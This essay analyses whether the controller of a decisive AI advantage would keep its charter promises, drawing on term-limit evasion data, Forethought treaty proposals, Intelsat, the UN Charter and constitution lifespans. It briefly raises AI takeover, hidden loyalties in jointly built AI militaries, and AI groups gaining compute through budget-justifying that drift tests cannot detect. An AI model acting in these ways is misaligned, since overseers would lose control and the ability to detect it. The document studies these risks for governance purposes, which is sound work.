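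Overcoming Bias' *More Than Death, Fear Decay* states that the chance of death rises with time for most complex systems and stays constant for some. If the winner's chance of losing power began at 10% and rose by five percentage points each period, it would have less than a 2% chance of holding power for ten periods.

Hanson also denies that immortality would produce stable values or world domination. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he notes that clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. Of the scenarios MacAskill describes, Hanson thinks only an extremely fast takeoff comes close to giving one power lasting control, and he doubts such a takeoff will happen.

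The evidence for decay is suggestive, but much of it comes from systems that nobody could restore to an earlier state. Hanson himself says that people can maintain most cars and buildings almost indefinitely by replacing worn parts. A government of AI systems might be even easier to renew, since it could restart old versions or have AI systems rewrite its tangled procedures. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid and inefficient like a large human bureaucracy. However, simplifying a legal code can remove a clause that someone relies on, so the maintenance that keeps a government in power might end an arrangement that the government had protected.

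Decay would also be less dangerous to a government without competitors. A badly run firm closes because its customers can go elsewhere, and neighbours can invade a badly run state. A badly run singleton might carry on, poorer and less competent, until it could no longer control its own population. In the meantime, it might keep the charter in force but be unable to deliver the promised benefits.

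Hanson still thinks lock-in is possible. He fears that central bodies strong enough to limit competition would fix values in place much sooner than competition would. But he expects even a power that dominated Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

### Assadi's conditions for choosing the future

Competition can also take the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future. The main historical example is again the rise of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. No one could have stopped this, because Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across the world.

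Assadi names three things that could prevent a future of this kind:

1. A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but have bad long-run effects.
2. Strong coordination could let several powers do the same by agreement.
3. Strong defence could let each power ignore its competitors.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, its probability has a lower limit:

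P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others).

If the three conditions have illustrative chances of 50%, 60% and 70%, the limit is 21%. To bring it below 1%, someone would have to be about 79% sure that each condition in turn would fail. Assadi gives no estimate himself, and he lowers the result to allow for the chance that humanity goes extinct or AI seizes power first.

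A single winner could meet the first condition, so Assadi's argument is compatible with lock-in. He agrees that AI systems with unchanging goals might let a civilisation keep its values. But a world government only makes choice possible, and it has to last. One that ruled for a million years and then split into competing states would have lasted for at most about a thousandth of the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

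Competition could also change values and commitments before anyone wins. Digital minds that are easy to copy and modify might evolve quickly to suit their jobs, losing goals, or even conscious experience, that brought no advantage. The eventual winner would then preserve whatever values remained. Similarly, a company racing its rivals might weaken its charter step by step, and have little of it left to protect once it was safe from them.

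Technological maturity would help a secure winner, but in a competitive world it might strengthen selection for competitive practices. Assadi suggests that many disadvantageous practices survive now because conditions change too quickly for more competitive practices to displace them. If technology stopped changing, selection would have time to eliminate them.

### Competition inside a singleton

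A singleton could try to replace outside pressure with internal competition. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies. If one province abolished poverty and another didn't, people could compare them as Soviet citizens compared their country with the West. Voters could then move, copy the better policy or elect someone who promised it. Such competition wouldn't make the future evolutionary in Assadi's sense, as long as someone had set it up for a purpose.

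But competition inside a singleton can't force change the way outside competition did. The Allies could defeat Germany without Hitler's permission, but a province can't raise an army unless the central authority allows it, and the central authority can stop an experiment that threatens its position. Internal competition can improve a singleton that is willing to learn, but it gives little protection against one that isn't.

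Internal competition might change a singleton without its consent. Suppose two groups of AI systems keep their original goals, but one gets slightly more computing power each year because it is better at justifying its budget. If that group's population grows 1% a year faster than the other's, it will go from 0.1% of the total to about 95% in a thousand years. Testing each AI for drift would not detect this, because none of them would have changed. The winner would also have to control how many copies of each AI exist, and not let the AI systems that benefit from growth set their own budgets.

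## Judging whether the winner would keep its own commitments

Suppose nothing can remove the winning company's directors, and their AI understands the company's charter and obeys the directors. They could then keep every promise in the charter. The best reason to expect them to abandon those promises anyway is that people keep many promises because somebody can punish them for a breach, and a decisive advantage would leave nobody able to punish the directors.

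A company that drops a public pledge today can lose customers, staff or a lawsuit. A government that breaks a treaty risks sanctions or war, and one that defaults on its debts pays more to borrow again. These penalties come from people who can harm the promise-breaker or withhold something it needs. A winner whose AI runs the factories, the courts and the army needs nothing from them and has little to fear, and a reputation for honesty loses most of its value to a winner with nobody left to bargain with.

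### Promises kept under pressure and convictions held for their own sake

Suppose keeping a promise costs the controller an amount C. Breaking it would bring a penalty F with probability p. The controller may also place some value V on keeping the promise whether or not anyone is watching. It then keeps the promise when

V + p × F ≥ C.

Victory cuts p to about zero, so the promise survives only if V is at least as large as C.

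Suppose a company with an annual profit of $50 billion has pledged a tenth of it to the public, which costs $5 billion a year. If it stopped paying, it would face an even chance of lawsuits and lost business worth $20 billion, an expected loss of $10 billion. Directors who care nothing for the public would therefore keep paying, as would directors who value keeping their word at $2 billion. After the company wins, the expected loss is zero, and both groups would gain by stopping, since even the second values keeping its word at less than the $5 billion saved.

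A controller who believes that God forbids lending at interest already turns down profitable loans that no court would punish her for making. Her V exceeds C even without penalties, and winning doesn't change that.

Winning could change how she treats everyone else, though. She puts up with banks today because voters and courts would stop her from closing them, but with a decisive advantage she could ban interest worldwide. Compromises between people with different convictions, such as religious toleration, minority rights and treaties, are therefore most at risk from a loss of enforcement, while the winner's own convictions are much safer.

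Pressure can also make a promise harder to keep. A company that limits its public giving because investors want higher returns might give more once it no longer needs their money.

A sincere controller and an insincere one may behave identically while the pressure lasts. Their past conduct is more informative where they could have broken a promise with little penalty or in secret. A founder who kept a burdensome promise after the other party could no longer enforce it has given good evidence of a high V, while one who rewrote each promise as soon as a constraint lifted has given evidence of a low V.

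As the controller gets richer, a promise to pay a fixed amount becomes easier to keep, assuming the controller cares about proportional changes in income, so that losing a tenth hurts equally at any level. Paying $10 billion a year takes a tenth of an income of $100 billion, but only 0.01% of an income of $100 trillion. A promise of 10% of income hurts just as much at either level. So once no one can enforce its promises, the controller is more likely to keep a guarantee that everyone will have enough to live on than a guaranteed share of the proceeds.

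The loss-of-enforcement argument is also weaker while several people share control. Outsiders cannot enforce commitments against a winner with a decisive advantage, but directors who need one another's votes can still punish a colleague who breaks the charter. The other directors lose that power if one of them gains sole command of the AI.

### What presidents do when their terms run out

Presidential term limits are a partial test, because they bind the most powerful person in the country. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) describes them as precommitments, by which a country restricts its own ability to keep a popular leader later.

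Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, studied all 234 cases, across 106 countries, in which a president's last permitted term expired between 2000 and August 2018. They used news reports and earlier research to establish what each president did. They counted any formal step, such as starting a constitutional amendment, as an attempt to stay. They counted an informal proposal only if the president took concrete steps and it caused serious unrest. Zambia's Frederick Chiluba met this test, although he withdrew his support the day before a bill was due in parliament. They did not count a president's joke about ruling for life.

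On 60 occasions, presidents tried to stay in office or their allies tried to keep them or another leader there. Forty of these attempts succeeded. That is about one attempt for every four terms that expired. Versteeg and colleagues estimate that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay, and about half did outside the strongest democracies.

| Main strategy | Attempts | Success rate |
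|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 100% |
| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 33% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 100% |

All 16 attempts to abolish presidential term limits by amendment succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add one more term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because the most powerful presidents try to abolish the limit and weaker ones ask for less, so the difference doesn't mean that abolition is easier. If they are right, the presidents who faced the least resistance removed the most of the constraint, which fits the loss-of-enforcement argument.

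Popular resistance was the usual reason attempts failed. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters burned the national legislature. Colombia's Constitutional Court, which blocked Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term, was the only national court to stop an attempt. Niger's court tried to stop one but failed. Courts helped the president in 30% of the successful cases.

This evidence applies only partly to an AI winner. We can learn little about restraint from the failures, because crowds and strikes would be far less effective against a government that AI systems ran and defended. Presidents who left on time were also not necessarily sincere in their commitment to leave. Ghana's Jerry Rawlings admitted that he had wanted to stay but did not try because he knew he would fail. The researchers correctly recorded no attempt, but in terms of the inequality, he left because of p × F.

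A term limit, however, requires leaders to give up power itself, which is about the hardest thing to ask of them. A secure ruler gives up much less by keeping a promise to fund hospitals, so the rate of term-limit evasion probably overstates how readily a winner would break that kind of promise. Presidents in the strongest democracies also made fewer attempts to evade term limits. They may have believed in the limits or expected to fail, and the data can't separate these explanations.

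Each president changed the constitution, replaced it or found a judge to reinterpret it, rather than simply ignoring it, because a legal route gave him a firmer claim to office. In Rwanda, 98.9% of voters approved the amendment that let Paul Kagame stay in office. The winning company's directors might likewise keep their charter but amend the clause that limits them, which would wipe away that commitment.

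Even this respect for procedure may depend on pressure. Versteeg and colleagues note nine earlier cases, from 1870 to 1993, in which leaders ignored term limits outright. A winner that needs nobody's approval has less reason to seek an amendment.

### Why a winner would hold on to power

Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with power than without it. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill adds that giving up control can seem morally reckless to whoever holds it. A liberal ruler would worry that fascists might take over later, and a fascist ruler would have the same worry about liberals and communists.

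*AGI and Lock-in* describes why groups with very different aims might want stability. Libertarians might want permanent limits on interference with individuals. People who are unsure of their values might want to protect the conditions in which later generations can deliberate. Nearly everyone might want to permanently prevent certain events, such as the use of a weapon that could end civilisation, because even one occurrence would be unacceptable.

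Longer lives would strengthen these motives, because a ruler who expected to be alive in two hundred years would have a selfish reason to care who governs then, even without an ideology or heirs.

If post-AI society is extremely rich, a controller could afford the security needed for stability without making anyone's life less comfortable, including his own. That matters most to people whose wants have a limit. A controller with unlimited wants, such as one who hopes to create as many happy minds as possible, would care mainly about how people use the resources of space over billions of years. Stability is close to essential for such a controller unless he discounts the distant future.

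MacAskill also expects the takeoff to give governments both tools to use against their opponents and an excuse to adopt them. If anyone could build a biological weapon, a government would have good reasons to introduce widespread surveillance, which would also help it find its opponents.

MacAskill cites religious and political purges as evidence that rulers act on such motives. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. In England, Mary I tried to entrench Catholicism by burning Protestants and ordering everyone to attend Mass, but she died after five years on the throne, and her successor, Elizabeth I, reversed her policies and outlawed Mass. Advanced AI could keep a ruler from dying and keep successors from reversing the ruler's policies.

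These examples show that the motive is common, but we can't use them to estimate how common, because a list of purges leaves out rulers who could have entrenched themselves and chose not to. George Washington, for example, left the presidency in 1797, when no law limited his terms.

All of this is evidence that a winner would keep its power, not that it would keep its promises. A winner that wants to stay in charge has a reason to preserve any commitment that helps it do so, such as a constitution that the public respects. It has an equally good reason to discard any commitment that limits its rule, such as a promise to share power, submit to outside judges or hand over to a successor.

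Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, argues that lock-in could happen even if most governments don't want it. He grants that a society able to lock in its features might not choose to. But a society that declines will get new chances to reconsider, while one that accepts lock-in for just a few years may never get another. If each generation has a 5% chance of choosing permanent lock-in, the chance that at least one of fifty generations chooses it is about 92%.

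Officials in elected governments try to improve people's lives and so keep changing things, which may make these governments less likely to choose lock-in. Karnofsky suggests that this motive could weaken as technology gives governments more control and leaves less to improve. He also describes a future of "true dynamism", in which people deliberately protect diversity and even some randomness. Such protection would lower the 5%, perhaps quickly enough that the society never locks in anything else. Karnofsky calls his treatment of lock-in one of the less developed parts of his series and says he is far from confident in it.

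His argument supports eventual lock-in better than it supports the survival of anything that exists today. If the fortieth generation makes the permanent choice, it will preserve its own values, and the thirty-nine generations before it will have had time to amend or forget the charter.

### Why a winner might change its mind

A controller can stay in power and still drop its charter after reconsidering it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that perhaps almost nobody would want to give up the freedom to do so.

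A controller that wants to keep its options open could later restore an arrangement it might otherwise have abolished permanently. But this also puts the arrangements it currently favours at risk, because it could drop them each time it reconsiders. For example, the directors might uphold the charter for a century out of conviction, then decide that one clause had been a mistake.

If reflection led everyone to similar values, it would matter much less who won. A ban on slavery might survive under almost any winner, but a custom peculiar to one country or religion would be unlikely to survive even if its own followers won.

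MacAskill accepts that a dictator might later give up power or reflect at length, but argues that reflection is less likely under a dictatorship, because moral progress often depends on open debate and on social pressure to answer opposing arguments. A dictator faces no such pressure and never has to meet anyone who disagrees. An AI adviser could raise objections, but only if the dictator asked for them, and it could just as easily explain how to stay in power.

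People may also gain the ability to edit their own minds. MacAskill imagines a zealot who chooses to become certain that his religion is true, so that no evidence could change his mind. A subtler version is a preference that includes the desire to keep it, such as wanting to obey a particular teacher and wanting that desire to last. The controller who opposes interest could make her conviction permanent in this way. The technique would help preserve a profit-sharing pledge only if someone in control already cared about the pledge enough to make that care permanent.

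MacAskill also argues that the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic. If he is right, the loss-of-enforcement argument becomes much stronger. Machiavellian people treat promises as tools, and psychopathic people feel little guilt about breaking them, so V would be close to zero for nearly every promise such a ruler made to others.

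He offers little evidence. He presents no measurements, and the only works on the psychology of dictators in his bibliography are a *Scientific American* article and a piece called *Psychopathology of Dictators*. Past dictators are also an imperfect guide, since many rose to power through violence, while the winner of an AI race might be an elected president, a company founder or a committee. The claim is plausible for anyone who has to fight for sole control at the end of the race, but weaker for someone who ends up in control because her laboratory happened to be ahead.

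The term-limit data suggest that unusual personalities may not be necessary. In 46 of the 60 cases, the leader first came to power through a democratic election.

### Whether a conscientious winner would keep its charter

A well-intentioned winner might let its charter lapse because it thought imposing any present values on the future would be wrong. Christiano makes an argument of this kind in *Against moral advocacy* (2013), where he considers attempts to change society's long-run values, for instance by making people care more about animals or God. He thinks success is far-fetched, but his main objection is that it would not be particularly desirable.

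In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Baumann summarises Christiano as arguing that spreading values is often zero-sum, because when one group campaigns for its values, others campaign for opposing ones and their efforts cancel out. Baumann disagrees in part, since values are rarely exact opposites (nobody wants to minimise total welfare) and advocacy can help people reflect. But he agrees that groups that deal with one another repeatedly have good reasons to cooperate.

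A standard model from game theory shows how victory affects those reasons. Suppose two groups each gain 3 points a year if both hold back and 1 point if both campaign. A group that campaigns alone gains 5 points that year, but both campaign every year after that. Holding back is then the better policy only if the contest has at least a 50% chance each year of continuing into the next. A decisive victory ends the contest, so the winner loses this reason for restraint.

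The winner's remaining reasons for restraint are any moral objection it has to imposing its values and the fact that tolerance often takes few resources. A controller who wants to fill distant galaxies with happy minds gives up almost nothing by leaving a few monasteries on Earth alone.

*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher Soares, addresses the people who might win. It argues that a small group may have to act decisively to stop others from destroying the world with AI, but that the group should then leave the question of how the future goes to a process that allows for moral growth. The group should make no lasting decisions until the immediate danger has passed. Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago. He opposes locking in the values of a whole modern society as much as those of one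 company.

If the winner took this advice, a charter promising to benefit everyone might survive as a general aim. But its detailed provisions, and those of today's constitutions, would probably be temporary.

In the comments on Soares's essay, one critic objects that no process is neutral. People who reflect can reach many different conclusions depending on where they start and how they proceed, so choosing the process already favours some values. Soares's defenders can answer that he only wants to avoid giving the winner's values an advantage over everyone else's. That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't make the outcome neutral between existing traditions. One defender says he doesn't expect Catholicism to survive careful reflection, because he thinks it is false. A Catholic might reasonably regard a future built on that process as a reset.

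Soares is optimistic that a winner would show such restraint. He thinks that anyone able to align a powerful AI has shown unusual competence and sanity, and that these qualities go with a willingness to share control. As far as he knows, all the serious alignment researchers are trying not to leave a personal mark on the future.

MacAskill expects the race to select for ruthlessness, while Soares expects it to select for wisdom. Both may be right, but about different people, because the researchers who align an AI may not be the executives or officials who end up directing it. Soares's evidence comes from people who did not yet have the power they were promising not to abuse. Promising restraint is easy at that stage and may earn people trust, so this is the kind of commitment they might break once nobody could enforce it.

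C. S. Lewis made a darker prediction in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He imagined a generation that masters human nature and can therefore decide the values of everyone born after it. The few in charge, whom he called the conditioners, would start out with a sense of duty. But once they could produce any conscience they liked, they could not use duty to decide whether to preserve duty. Lewis expected them to fall back on their own appetites. If he was right, a controller with complete power over values might lose even sincere convictions.

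In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith replies that people can use their values to judge a proposed change to those values. A woman who loves joy would refuse to make herself love suffering instead, even if she could, because she can see that the change would lead her to create suffering. This is a good answer to the claim that such power must dissolve a ruler's convictions, but it doesn't show that any particular ruler has convictions stronger than his appetites.

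Lewis also believed that without an objective moral law, anyone who shapes the values of later generations is a tyrant. Carlsmith thinks this goes too far, because it would condemn ordinary parents and teachers. He distinguishes between rewriting an existing person's mind and creating a new person who has certain values from the start. Rewriting someone's mind usually violates what that person wants. Carlsmith would allow it in extreme cases, for example if a Nazi were about to shoot five children and the only way to stop him were to give him a drug that made him kind and disloyal to Hitler. He would not allow it for someone whose odd values harmed nobody.

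Creating new people can be tyrannical too, as when a dictator fills the world with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Carlsmith therefore wants civilisation to become much wiser before it makes irrevocable choices, and wants the process to be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate. But he doesn't think a winner should refuse all influence over future values, because that would leave them to chance, natural selection and whoever else was willing to shape them.

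A winner who followed the rule against rewriting minds would leave today's believers and citizens as they are, but could still strongly influence the fate of their traditions by choosing which new minds to create. For example, if a religion kept all of its billion members while the population grew to a trillion, and none of the new minds shared the faith, its share of the population would fall to 0.1%.

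## Writing commitments that bind a winner and can still be revised

If drafters can't rely on the winner's conscience, they have to bind the winner while others still have something to bargain with. If the company in the example promises to share its profits with a rival while either could still win, the rival can promise the same in return. If the company makes the promise only after winning, it gets nothing in return and can take the promise back. The commitment also has to keep working once nobody outside can punish a breach, and it has to allow corrections, because people writing rules for a world they have never seen will get some of them wrong. These two requirements conflict, since a procedure that lets honest successors repair a mistake may also let a winner remove a promise it regrets.

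### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) models a race between the United States and China in which the winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to either government. At even odds, each would be as happy with a guaranteed 100 units as with the race, but an equal split would give each 5,000.

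In general, a power with probability p of winning would accept any guaranteed amount above 10^(4p) units. The surplus from a deal is whatever remains after both sides have received their minimum.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Surplus, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
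| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

The leader will no longer accept an equal split once its chance of winning passes about 92%. Waiting also reduces the surplus on average. If the odds are even today and tomorrow's news will make one side a 90% favourite, the surplus will fall from 98% to 60% whichever side the news favours. Forethought proves that the expected surplus never grows with time, even if one side is already ahead. The weaker side should therefore be willing to offer the stronger one a larger share to sign now.

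The model assumes that both governments agree on the odds, which may be too optimistic. If each believes it has a 95% chance of winning, each will demand 6,310 units, and together they will demand more than there are. The model also assumes that both governments dislike risk. A government that valued the ten-thousandth unit as much as the first would gain nothing by trading a 50% chance of getting everything for a guaranteed half.

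Individuals could make similar deals. Someone who mainly wants a comfortable life could give up part of a possible fortune in exchange for a guaranteed minimum. But common-law courts generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, so a deal about a future distribution of space resources might need private enforcement. People may also sell their claims for too little. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people, struggling with hyperinflation, sold theirs almost immediately for very little.

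Forethought suggests limiting the share of their future resources that people can commit, perhaps to 10%. The parties could also agree that a later AI model may void the deal if it finds that one of them misjudged it, given what they could have known at the time. This clause would let the parties correct a mistake, but it is dangerous if the winner chooses the model.

### Treaties that AI systems enforce

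Signing a deal early doesn't stop the eventual winner from breaking it. In Forethought's model, a power that had agreed to an equal split and then became certain of victory could gain 5,000 units by breaking the agreement.

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes that parties with different values could jointly design AI systems whose goal is to uphold their compromise, and give those systems the military power to enforce it. MacAskill calls for verification in his essay for Forethought. For a treaty between two countries, this verification would have to cover every military and law-enforcement AI on both sides, and today's tools can't do that reliably.

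Forethought describes several ways to make such a treaty binding:

- Each power could install AI systems that damage its own assets if it cheats, or that retaliate against cheating by the other side even when retaliation no longer serves any purpose. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system worked on a similar principle, though AI could match its response to the size of the breach. The weakness is that the other side has to confirm that the device is real and will work.
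- The powers could jointly build a neutral military run by AI. Nobody has managed this with human soldiers, partly because capturing such a force would become everyone's main aim. AI systems that both sides had designed and inspected might resist capture, but a hidden loyalty in them would give one side everything.
- The powers could grow in step, so that neither ever gets far enough ahead to win by a single breach. Each has to be able to see what the other is doing, and both have to value future cooperation. Arms-control treaties used satellites and inspections for this, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty even limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable. A software breakthrough would be much easier to hide than a missile field.

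Forethought is unsure whether any of this would hold, but is more hopeful than not. The neutral military comes closest to keeping the treaty enforceable, because it could still punish a signatory that had outgrown its rival. But it would have to be stronger than either signatory, so it would in effect become the singleton, and the treaty would then depend on who could change the military's instructions.

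### Shared control with fixed votes

Governments could instead own the winning project together from the start. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a plain-English draft treaty for this, which its author expects to be wrong in many details. The nine founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States gets 52% of the votes, so it can take most decisions alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). These decisions include amending the treaty, releasing model weights and limiting what the AI may be aligned to.

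Physical safeguards support the voting rules. Half the project's computing power sits outside the United States, and leaders of every founding member can use a kill switch on the data centres. If engineers can make it work, the members also hold separate parts of the encrypted model weights, and no one can decrypt them unless at least two-thirds of the founders agree. A government that ignored a vote would then have no working AI. But the safeguards protect the other members only while the strongest one needs the shared equipment, so they would do little against a government that had already copied the running model or trained its own replacement.

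Fixed voting shares are meant to stop a country from taking over the project by outgrowing the others. After AGI, a country might be able to create digital citizens, or raise children with artificial wombs and robot carers, very quickly. Under one person, one vote, the fastest-growing country could then gain control. Forethought therefore favours shares that reflect each country's size at the start and then stay the same, but concedes that they could become very disproportionate. If two countries begin with equal populations and votes and one grows a hundredfold, each of its citizens ends up with a hundredth of the influence of a citizen of the other.

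The draft also gives the United States a veto over amendments, because all the other members together hold only 48% of the votes.

### Intelsat's interim terms

Nobody knows how to design a good government for a world with superintelligence, so Forethought wants the first arrangement to be explicitly temporary. Its draft treaty calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The proposal follows the example of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network.

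Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the interim agreements that the United States signed with its allies in 1964, when it had a large lead in satellite technology. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points on top of the American vote, so the United States couldn't make them alone. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

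In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) required a committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and the United States to convene a conference within three months of the report. The parties aimed to have the new terms in force by the start of 1970.

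The new terms took effect in February 1973, three years late, but they changed who held power. They capped the American share of the vote at 40%, transferred management from an American company to Intelsat itself, and included a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems.

The interim agreement was to stay in force until permanent terms replaced it, so the United States might have gained by stalling, but it had reasons not to. It had wanted control mainly over early choices, such as the type of satellite, and had made those choices by 1969. It also needed other countries to build ground stations, or at least allow them, and any member could withdraw on three months' notice. Everyone had also expected the American lead to shrink.

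A country or company that is winning a fast takeoff would be in the opposite position, with a growing lead and less need for partners every month. Intelsat is good evidence that a leader will trade later influence for a quick start, but much weaker evidence about whether it will honour that trade after becoming stronger than anyone expected.

Renegotiation dates have other weaknesses, though they may make agreement easier. The signatories of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after thirty years, which arguably made agreement possible, since they didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one side has become much stronger by the review date, the new terms will favor that side. Both sides may also race to be in the better position by then, and the original deal may collapse before it expires.

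A deadline five years after AGI might also be far too late. If the takeoff lasts one year, the conference could meet four years after somebody has won. An earlier trigger would help, such as the first AI that can do most AI research unaided. The treaty should also specify what happens if the talks fail. If the interim terms continue, whoever benefits from them has a reason to stall, and if they lapse, the strongest party can do as it likes. Fallback terms that the leader would dislike give it a reason to negotiate.

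### The UN Charter's veto over its own amendment

The UN Charter shows how a temporary balance of power can become a lasting rule. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China agreed on its outline in 1944, and the victors then gave themselves permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over its main decisions.

In *Research note on the UN Charter*, a tentative history based on about twenty hours of research, van der Merwe and Hadshar write that the veto was probably close to inevitable. The US Congress insisted on an American veto, and the Soviet Union would have needed one to match. France's seat depended much more on chance. Churchill apparently wanted another European power to balance American influence, and the French had to be persuaded to accept the seat.

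In *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024), James disputes that the vetoes were inevitable, citing other designs for the Security Council proposed at the time. These proposals show that other designs were conceivable, but not that Congress or Stalin would have accepted them.

Under Article 108 of the United Nations Charter, an amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Each of the five can therefore block any attempt to remove its own veto. Article 109 allows a conference to review the whole Charter, and no permanent member can veto the decision to hold one, but the conference's recommendations take effect only if all five ratify them.

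The Charter also set a date for considering a review. If no conference had met by the General Assembly's tenth annual session, a proposal to call one would automatically go on the agenda. That session came in 1955, and the conference has never met. *Reviving Article 109* (Sharei, 2026) still describes the provision as dormant. A date for discussing a review is much weaker than a date on which the old terms expire.

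Members have amended the UN Charter only five times, all between 1965 and 1973, to make room for the many countries that joined after decolonisation. The Stimson Center's *Revising the United Nations Charter* (2024) argues that no further significant reform is possible without abolishing the veto.

Other changes came through interpretation. Members began to treat a permanent member's abstention as agreement. The People's Republic of China took China's seat from the government in Taipei in 1971. Russia later took the Soviet Union's seat, so the privileges of 1945 outlasted one of the states that had negotiated them.

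Democracy Without Borders describes a proposal for getting around the veto, modelled on the American founders' decision to replace the Articles of Confederation instead of amending them. If a permanent member blocked reforms that most countries wanted, those countries could found a new organisation, also called the United Nations, that would inherit the old one's rights. That might work against a power that needs the other countries, but a winner with a decisive advantage could ignore the new organisation, just as it could ignore Article 108. The Charter's durability is therefore evidence about how long rules last among several strong states when none can impose its will on the rest.

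### How long written constitutions last

Most national constitutions have been much less durable than the UN Charter. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, counted 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. By 2006, countries had replaced 518 and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by the same researchers, reports that only half last more than nineteen years. Elkins and colleagues also recount that Thomas Jefferson proposed that constitutions expire after nineteen years, so that the dead would not govern the living.

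If a constitution's risk of ending were the same every year, a median lifespan of nineteen years would mean a yearly risk of about 3.6%. A new constitution would then have an 83% chance of lasting five years and less than a 3% chance of lasting a century. Averages differ by region. Jones, a legal scholar, finds a mean of 43 years for 95 constitutions in Western Europe and North America, although a few very old documents can greatly raise a mean.

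Parts of a constitution can survive its replacement. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a replaced constitution and its successor, and 0.98 between a constitution's text before and after amendment.

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* traces most replacements of constitutions to ambitious leaders, often during a war or another crisis. It identifies three features that help constitutions last: flexibility, specific wording and the inclusion of many groups. Flexibility helps because a leader who can amend a constitution has less reason to discard it. But the amendment may remove the clause that restrained the leader, as has happened with presidential term limits.

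A fast takeoff would combine a severe crisis with unusually ambitious leaders, so a charter that has to survive one may not last the estimated nineteen years. If a secure winner's AI systems enforce the charter afterwards, it may last far longer.

### Allowing change only through approved routes

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the best institution might resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. AI systems would then guard the company's charter against rebellion, bribery, stolen credentials and secret retraining, but would let voters change it. Protecting the charter in this way requires many of the same tools as freezing it completely.

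The obvious objection is that whoever controls the approved route for revising the charter controls the charter. A winner could decide who can vote, which proposals reach the ballot and what voters hear about them, and could change the AI that interprets the result. Moral reflection is open to the same abuse. Forethought suggests that two people could settle a bet on a moral question by agreeing in advance on an AI model, a date and the wording of the question. It concedes that they would have to negotiate over the model and the wording, but a winner could choose both without negotiating.

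A simple calculation shows roughly how serious the objection is. Nine members vote on amendments, and each independently has an 80% chance of supporting a good amendment and a 20% chance of supporting a bad one. In the last column, one member dictates the votes of four others.

| Votes needed | Good amendment passes | Bad amendment passes | Bad amendment passes if one member controls five votes |
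|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 98% | 2% | 20% |
| 6 of 9 | 91% | 0.3% | 12% |
| 9 of 9 | 13% | 0.00005% | 0.03% |

With independent voters, requiring six votes blocks nearly all bad amendments and few good ones. Once one member controls five votes, the same rule gives much less protection. Requiring unanimity protects against capture but also blocks most corrections, which is roughly the UN's situation.

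Drafters can make capture harder by giving different bodies the power to propose, approve and interpret amendments, and by delaying each change long enough for opponents to organise. They can also forbid any amendment that would abolish later votes. These safeguards have to be built into the AI systems before anyone wins. Otherwise, a single winner who already controls those systems would decide which sources of change to endorse, and the objection would be correct.

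### Five things to check in a clause

1. Trigger date: when does the clause take effect, and who decides that the moment has come? A duty that begins "after AGI" may begin after somebody has won.
2. Enforcer: who could make the winner comply, and would they still be able to after its victory? Courts, customers and trading partners probably wouldn't. A jointly controlled AI might.
3. Amendment rule: who can change the clause, reinterpret it or retrain the AI that applies it? If the party it restrains can do any of these alone, the clause depends on that party's goodwill.
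4. Expiry: does the clause end on a fixed date, and what applies if nobody has agreed on a replacement by then?
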